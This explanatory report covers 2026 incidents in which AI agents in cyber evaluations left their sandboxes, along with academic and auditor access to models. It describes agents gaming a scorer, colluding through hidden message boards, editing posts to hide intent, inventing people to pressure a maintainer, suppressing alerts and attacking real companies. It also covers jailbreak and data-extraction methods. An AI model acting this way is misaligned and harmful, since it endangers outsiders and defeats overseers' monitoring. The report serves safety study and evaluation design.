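The pilot also required more trust in Google than the design is supposed to require. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker conspire. Here the cloud provider was also the developer under test, and its services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. Rewriting the model's code so outsiders could check all of it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI agreed to proceed without this step. Google employees also make up much of the paper's author list. None of this suggests anything leaked, but an auditor who distrusted Google would have had limited means of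 checking whether anything had.

The model fitted on a single Nvidia chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues name a multi-chip setup as the next step. The auditors also saw only the model's answers, so the pilot protected a black-box test but didn't give them deeper access. An enclave could in principle run white-box tools and release only their findings. Each new tool would need its own code review, and the auditing games suggest that investigators have to try many tools before one works.

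## Incidents in which models left their test environments

The models in the enclave trials only answered questions. A model that runs commands also needs a sandbox to keep those commands from affecting outsiders. Several sandboxes failed to do this during tests in 2026.

### What a sandbox for an acting model consists of

The model usually runs on the developer's servers, and the sandbox is a separate virtual computer that carries out the model's commands. Network limits determine which other machines that computer can reach. The strictest setting allows only the connection to the model, but many tests also let the model download software. Testers should keep credentials, such as passwords and API keys, out of the sandbox, because the model can use any it finds there.

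Monitoring means that people or programs check the model's commands, written reasoning and network traffic. These checks need to happen during the run to prevent harm, since later checks can only discover it. Stop rules set out what ends a run and who may end it. The test instructions also need to specify which systems the model may attack, because a hacking test without that limit is an open-ended instruction to break into systems.

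Nearly all the incidents below happened in capture-the-flag tests. The tester hides a piece of data, called the flag, and tells the model to get it by breaking into a simulated system.

### Internet access allowed on purpose

In July, the UK's AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

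In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent also left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents used them. OpenAI (2026) reported that Sol had used real outside accounts and made attack code reachable from the public internet, but found no evidence that any outside system had connected.

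On 28 July, three days after the test began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

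AISI correctly says this was not a sandbox escape, since it had allowed internet access and no agent attacked AISI's systems. But the sandbox protected only AISI from the agents, not the maintainer or anyone else outside it.

A faulty prompt contributed by making the task appear unsolvable within the rules in some runs. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt listed the networks to attack and some that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

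*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's replay of the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

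These findings make it harder to excuse a model's bad behavior in a test by saying it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment anyway. However, the replays really were simulated, so a model that said so was correct, even if its reasons were poor.

### Isolation left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

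In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it treated the target |
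|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company that shared the fictional target's name, and several hundred rows of its live data | Recognised it as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and a security firm's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually recognised it as real and stopped |
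| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Not yet studied in depth |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to step in. Anthropic tried to contact the companies affected by the first three incidents, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, which led the models to explain away signs that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

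Experiments support the new explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also restarted the research model, whose decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July report. It continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

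OpenAI's models had the same problem at Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the site, apparently through a basic security flaw, and then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. In August, OpenAI said it had found no effects beyond that site's own data. This was a common-cause failure, since one contractor's set-up had failed for at least two competing developers.

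Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta's test was accidentally connected to the internet. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that there were three companies.

### Isolation that the models overcame

The break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that a sandbox can fail even when its operator meant to seal it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit flaws in software. The models refused less than usual, ran without the filters used in products, and had no direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package service, which had its own connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in this service.

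The problem began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in the package service. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity late that month, but the leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

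The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 12 July and then targeted OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face itself found and stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and that day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

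The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI also found that the models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the same findings under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model.

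METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

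OpenAI's figures support the link with impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Another hesitated, then treated a different agent's "GO" post as authorisation and carried on.

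METR's agreed questions covered only the agents' behavior up to 13 July. They excluded the earlier signs in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also say that, when drafting the report and agreeing redactions, they were influenced by the risk that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

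The evidence of the agents' motive comes largely from what they wrote, and Anthropic's revised report is a reason to be careful with such evidence. In this case, though, their actions were consistent with what they wrote. They set up elaborate experiments to learn about the scorer, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller failure, which happened while staff were using a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was told to post the results of a benchmark only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them to a public site. The harm was slight. Other people trying to break the benchmark's record saw the idea and used it.

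OpenAI paused access because of this and similar incidents. It then built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access. When it replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. A developer's own staff are also an access tier, and they often get a model before outside testers do.

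### Why a test can be the riskiest use of a model

An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do has good reason to remove its filters, because a model that refuses a task doesn't show whether it could do it. The auditor also has reason to provide a realistic environment, since a model without ordinary tools may look weaker than it is. The auditor then sets a difficult goal and leaves the model to pursue it for hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The tested configuration can therefore be more dangerous than any the developer sells.

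The safeguards on public products would probably have stopped most of these incidents. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Each company ran its own checks after the incidents. Mythos 5 also runs without the cyber filters for approved users, and Anthropic said in August that it was preparing similar safety practices for them.

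In the invented audit, most of the expected harm came from a 1% chance that the sandbox would fail. The real incidents suggest how much that chance can vary. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference, because AISI's runs all used one hard challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's came from many tests.

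Even at a rate of one failure in 23,500 runs, an evaluation with 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one failure if each run failed independently. But the actual failures clustered, with four of the six bad runs coming from the same test, in which the target's name matched a real company's. Finding the few badly built tests should therefore reduce the risk more than cutting the number of runs.

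Defenders reply that the tests exposed dangerous behavior before it could do more damage elsewhere. AISI says it exists to uncover such behavior before more capable models spread. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

This reply is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release and has since restricted access to. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which approved customers could already use when AISI ran its test. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe.

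The incidents at least showed developers what to test for. In Anthropic's simulation of one of them, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a model with unsupervised internet access.

The simulations also weaken the case for testing on the open internet, because they reproduced much of the behavior without involving outsiders. Anthropic is cautious about its results because a simulation can't establish how a model would act if it were sure its targets were real. Still, it would be sensible to start with simulations and connect models to the internet only for questions simulations can't answer.

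### What testers have changed

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together quite different failures, but that monitoring was missing in all of them. OpenAI's records show that it already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but was not running them on the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

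AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October. Anthropic also stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners. It resumed them after asking every partner that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, most of which address a specific failure.

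| New practice | Who uses it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access unless the test needs it | AISI, Anthropic and its partners | AISI's agents used an open connection against outsiders |
| Check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | Anthropic and its partners | Irregular's tests were online by mistake |
| Have the model try to break out first, under close supervision | Anthropic and its partners | OpenAI's models found unknown flaws |
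| Confirm that the task has a legitimate solution | AISI, Anthropic and its partners | Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways |
| Give limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet" | Anthropic and its partners | Prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access |
| Monitor runs live and stop those that go out of scope | AISI, Anthropic and its partners | Unauthorised activity went on for hours or days |

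OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tests and training where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the model's behavior in the Mythos 5 incident. But when the company ran a new after-the-fact monitor on the incident, it raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Tests therefore also need monitoring that ignores the model's explanations, such as AISI's alert, which was triggered by network traffic.

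Live monitoring suits audits better than the filters on public products do, because those filters block hacking in general and would spoil a test of hacking ability. A monitor configured for the scope of the test can let the model attack the simulated network without restriction and intervene only when the model targets anything else. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

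These practices cost money and require security skills that a small evaluator or university laboratory may lack. A developer could let such groups use its own sandbox, but it would then control the environment where outsiders test its model.

The practices are not general law either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help develop shared standards and is not seeking to impose requirements. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on its cyber security site.

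### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

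Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him, since its staff had seen agents reach the internet six weeks before the attack. It is harder to say whether the people in charge should have foreseen a break-in at another company, because the warning never reached them in a form they understood.

The case could affect testing well beyond OpenAI. Liability gives developers a strong reason to seal and monitor their sandboxes, but also a reason to publish less, because Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own disclosures. One from October said that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court order that required both safer tests and prompt disclosure would avoid rewarding developers for withholding such information.

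### The failures and successes nobody counts

Nobody knows how often models leave their test environments. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Neither total is a count of sandbox failures, because an agent can cheat on a task or ignore an instruction without leaving its sandbox.

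The known cases are those that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so a company that never searched its records would look safer than one that did. Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and found the fourth by accident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for signs of similar behavior.

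Many evaluators have presumably tested models with reduced safeguards without trouble, but they rarely publish how many runs they did or which runs had internet access. The disclosed incidents show that sandboxes can fail in several ways, but they give little indication of how often a competent audit goes wrong.

Even a public incident report may omit details that others need to learn from it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) had already argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were insufficient for understanding such events, and that structured details, such as the prompts involved, would help find the causes. For sandbox failures, the most useful additions would be the number of runs, the network settings, the safeguards removed, and how thoroughly the tester searched. AISI and Anthropic have published much of this for their own incidents. If evaluators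 also published it for tests in which nothing happened, outsiders could begin to estimate the chance of failure used in the formula for expected harm.

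## Academic access in practice, from GPT-2 to 2026

Academics have had special access to language models since 2019, longer than most auditors or vetted specialists have. Developers first let them study a model before its release, then gave them copies of the weights, and now mostly give them free subscriptions. Each arrangement shows how one kind of access worked in practice, though nobody designed it as an experiment.

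### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English. The company published the weights of the smallest version but held back the larger ones, fearing that people would use them for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, research groups at Cornell, Oregon, Texas and the Middlebury Institute studied the model in partnership with OpenAI.

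Outside researchers' results helped OpenAI decide whether to release the full GPT-2 model. A terrorism research centre at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

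OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of fake news followed that release either. The delay was useful mainly because it gave people time to study the model.

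### Weights on request

In May 2022, Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B, a model about as large as GPT-3, only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. It published smaller versions for anyone to download. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Meta's team hoped outsiders would help make such models more robust and less biased or toxic.

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA on similar terms, deciding case by case who would get the weights. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the web forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but it could not remove the copies on people's own machines. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, so it is unclear whether an approved researcher broke the terms or someone else obtained a researcher's copy.

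Meta had screened applicants for both models, but OPT-175B did not spread in the same way, most likely because of its size. It takes up about 350 gigabytes and needs several specialised chips to run, while volunteers soon had the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop. With LLaMA, Meta therefore had to screen out far more people who wanted a copy and could use it.

A developer can take back hosted access to a model but not its weights, as Stanford University's Alpaca shows. In March 2023, researchers there trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, for under $600, and put a demonstration called Alpaca online. They closed it about a week later, citing the cost and weak content filters. But the training data and code stayed public, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could still build much the same model.

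Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane point out in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the owner of a hosted model can also tighten its limits as people discover new kinds of misuse. But even if the owner closes the model, users keep the answers they have already received, including any working attack code.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes offering downloads "only to credentialed researchers" when a model exceeds safety thresholds but has clear scientific value. Meta also vetted applicants for LLaMA, and the weights leaked anyway. The paper also suggests structured access in a sandboxed environment, which would be less convenient for researchers but would let the provider revoke access if it admitted the wrong person.

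### What harm the leak did

In June 2023 two US senators warned Meta in a letter that people could use the leaked model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. There is still no well-documented case of serious harm that depended on the leaked copy.

One reason is that criminals had alternatives. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, which its makers had published for anyone to use. Another is that Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023, five months after the first release. This made it hard to single out the leak as the cause when Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted a Llama model.

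A privately run model also sends its developer no logs, so investigators would rarely know which copy a criminal had used. The lack of traced harm is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. It is more reassuring that LLaMA could do little that was dangerous. That would not be true of a leaked copy of Mythos 5.2, so a developer should not use LLaMA's history to predict the harm from such a leak.

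The benefits are easier to trace because academics publish their work. Google published the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers that studied it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found that the number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Released weights attract researchers even after better models appear, which is good for science but leaves the newest closed models less studied.

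### Free seats for scientists

OpenAI launched the largest academic programme so far on 29 July 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. By 10 August, the company had received more than 13,000 applications. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues, so these applications represented up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI put new applicants on a waiting list and allocated the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants.

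Choosing research projects by lottery is unusual, but it stops a developer from favouring friendly academics, at least among the people it considers eligible.

The pilot eventually reached 20,000 researchers in 33 countries, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the limit to 200,000 people. The new round offered 50,000 first-come, first-served grants, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators.

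As the programme grew, it offered each recipient less access. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* described the July offer as roughly equal to a ChatGPT Pro account, which cost $200 a month. The November grants are for ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan with lower usage limits.

In the pilot, OpenAI vetted people mostly by checking where they worked. It accepted applicants from degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity and asked them to describe their research and how they planned to use the model. Invited colleagues had to prove their affiliation, but the announcement includes no requirement that they describe their research, so OpenAI may have known the plans of only one person in a full group of five.

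That is probably good enough for this tier. The participants get the models that OpenAI sells to everyone, so a dishonest chemist who is refused a free seat can buy one. The company says about 1.3 million people already use ChatGPT each week for advanced science and mathematics. In the formula for expected harm, the programme adds a few users to this very large public tier and changes little else.

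For the same reason, the programme does little to support scrutiny of the model. Axios points out that it serves people who use AI in science and mathematics more than people who study AI, and that it doesn't provide model weights or training data. A computer scientist could use a free seat to test ChatGPT's behavior, but would see no more of the model than any subscriber does.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise.

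智东西 reports that scientists in a survey of 251 participants estimated they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI for the same quality, though nearly half struggled to check its output. People who have just received a free product may overrate it, and all three researchers work for OpenAI or under contract to it. The finding about reading and writing is more reliable because it is based on what people sent rather than on their own estimates.

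To protect privacy, OpenAI had software sort the messages by research activity, and the research team did not read them. This was sensible, but it means the study can't show whether any participant tried to misuse the model.

### Credits, universities and public computing

Most other programmes also pay for access to ordinary models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes that were open in September 2026. Developers ran six, a US government agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. The exception among the developers' six is Anthropic's programme for life scientists, which can relax some biology safeguards for people who pass a stricter check.

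| Programme | What academics get | Who chooses them | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | OpenAI | Same as paying customers |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | API credits | OpenAI | Mostly the same as paying customers |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Seats | Anthropic | Same as paying customers |
| Anthropic's external researcher and AI for Science programmes | API or project credits | Anthropic | Same as paying customers |
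| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Computing time, donated credits | US National Science Foundation | Same as paying customers |
| Toronto, Stanford and Connecticut schemes | API, cloud or computing credits | A university or consortium | Same as paying customers |

API credits are more useful than seats for studying models, because a program can send thousands of test prompts and record the answers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that four developers subsidised such access. Application reviews took about four weeks at Anthropic and up to six at OpenAI. The report also found that developers could steer research through the credits they gave. OpenAI gave the NAIRR $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic's credits were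 not for research on model safety.

With enough public computing, a university can run a model whose weights are public and inspect everything inside it, which credits don't allow. The NAIRR therefore supports white-box research on open-weight models and black-box research on closed ones.

When Congress was still planning the NAIRR, Anderljung and colleagues had hoped it would host models itself and let academics fine-tune them and examine their internals through an interface. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. The cost would have been modest, at least at the time. They estimated that $9.5 million, about the price of training one large model, could give every AI doctoral student in the US five times the computing needed for a typical study of bias in a language model.

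Such a service depends on developers' cooperation, which Anderljung and colleagues expected to be the hardest part. Harrington and Vermeulen describe the pilot as providing donated credits and computing time instead. Academics who receive them still use the developer's usual interface.

### Awards that nobody can use

Even a free subscription can take a long time to reach a laboratory. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, describes a 25-seat workspace that a developer awarded to a research team. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, including free ones. The team leader asked for permission, described the planned work, said it would not involve confidential data, and received a ticket. Nobody had replied eighteen days later, and there was still no answer when Lavinda's paper came out.

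Lavinda was the team leader, and one case cannot show how common such delays are. The comparison of the ten programmes suggests that others could run into the same problem. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it. In eight or nine, it was unclear whether a researcher could start work without further permission from an employer. (Lavinda had AI models code the documents twice, and the two runs disagreed on how to classify half of the programmes on this last point.)

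Between five and seven of the programmes also did not say who was responsible for the actions of users, including those added later. This gap matters more for risk than the missing end dates. If a student in a 25-seat group misuses the model, it may be unclear whether the professor, the university or the developer should have noticed.

Other academics are shut out by price or by where they live. Developers restrict access in China, for example, which produces many papers for the main AI conferences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer leading models at a discount and without regional limits. These resellers weaken the controls that access tiers depend on, because the developer may see only the reseller's account. They may also supply a different model from the one they advertise, in which case the researcher's results describe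 the wrong system.

### Rules that get in the way of studying a model

Researchers who study a model's safeguards may have to break the developer's rules, because the obvious way to test whether the model will produce forbidden material is to request it. Scientists who use a model to summarise papers rarely have this problem.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers and drew on their own experience as researchers. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. They gave few details, to protect the people involved, but could describe one case. An artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation. The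 suspensions cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

The artist would not have qualified for most academic programmes, which check for a university post. Harrington and Vermeulen raise the same concern about researchers at advocacy groups, who often study a technology's social effects.

It is unclear how often suspensions happen. Longpre and colleagues admit that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought rates were quite low overall. The fear of a ban can still change what people study, since a ban could interrupt all the work of a laboratory that uses a single account. Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder attacks to test, or who told only close contacts what they had found. But their sample was informal, and it left out anyone whom the rules had deterred from starting.

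Research also depends on the model staying available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would close Codex, its model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about 100 papers had used Codex and that nobody would be able to repeat their experiments. In response to researchers' complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its Researcher Access Program. This was one of the few times a general academic programme offered something ordinary customers could not get.

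Keeping a model's name and weights unchanged is not always enough for reliable research. Harrington and Vermeulen describe two image generators, from OpenAI and Google, that added words to users' prompts without telling them, to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A researcher who didn't know this might have attributed the effect to the model instead of the filter. Google did offer stable versions of Gemini with an announced end date, which at least lets a team finish its experiments before a version is withdrawn.

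### Safe harbour and independent mediation

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules would usually require researchers to keep a flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

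The legal threat comes mainly from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who get into computers without permission, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Neither clearly covers a person who persuades a chatbot to break its rules. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to use a system don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think this may protect researchers with an ordinary account, but that the law is still unclear enough to deter people.

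Researchers also asked for an exemption from copyright law to study bias in AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests, refused in October 2024, largely because the obstacles seemed to come from companies' terms and account bans rather than from copyright law. If so, a promise from companies not to ban researchers would help them more than a promise not to sue.

The promise to protect researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because a monitoring system can't distinguish a researcher who tries to extract a recipe for a weapon from a criminal who wants the recipe. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. A trusted body such as a university could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse under its API keys. Or the developer could suspend accounts as usual, then let researchers appeal to an independent reviewer.

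The second option takes less work and suits most subjects, because a researcher who loses a week can be compensated. For biological weapons, approval in advance is worth the extra work, since it makes less sense to exempt someone from monitoring first and judge their motives later. But a university may be reluctant to accept liability for a colleague's jailbreaks if it can't answer a ticket about free subscriptions within 18 days.

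Harrington and Vermeulen want governments to set up an independent body that decides which researchers get access and how much, because developers can otherwise favour projects that suit them. The EU has a similar system for social media. Its Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, and two non-profit groups have used the law to ask Microsoft for data about its Copilot chatbot.

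Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though its exact scope was unclear. Later in 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for security research, but they could not tell whether any developer's safe harbour covered reports of harmful answers. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which gives the least protection to researchers whose work the companies are most likely to dislike.

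The university and government schemes in Lavinda's comparison partly provide independent mediation, because someone other than the developer picks the recipients. That alone does not stop the developer from suspending recipients afterwards.

The best example of a technical safe harbour was a single event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, where Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI let a crowd of visitors attack their models. The visitors used secured laptops and accounts with high limits, their attacks did not trigger bans, and the organisers had a process for reporting flaws. The event shows that developers can provide a technical safe harbour when they want to, at least for models with the abilities of 2023.

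### Flaws that academics found

Longpre and colleagues list more than a dozen studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models. Some outsiders got past safeguards by writing in languages rare in the training data, and others removed safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. Cases where such a discovery made a model safer are harder to find.

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. After a while, the model sometimes printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team spent about $200 on queries, told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then stopped complying with such requests. The researchers warned that this blocked the attack but did not remove the memorised data from the model.

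In the same year, a team at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found strings of apparent gibberish that made models answer harmful requests. They developed the strings on Vicuna, a chatbot that other academics had built from LLaMA, and many also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. The team warned the companies, which could block the published strings but not the method for generating new ones. Meta's release had helped researchers find a flaw in its competitors' products, and attackers with the leaked weights could have used the same method.

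OpenAI and Google also changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues extracted a model's last layer, though company researchers did much of that work, so it was only partly outside research. Attacks through fine-tuning have been harder to prevent. Academics showed in 2023 that these attacks worked on OpenAI's service, and Murphy and colleagues found that hosted models were still vulnerable two years later.

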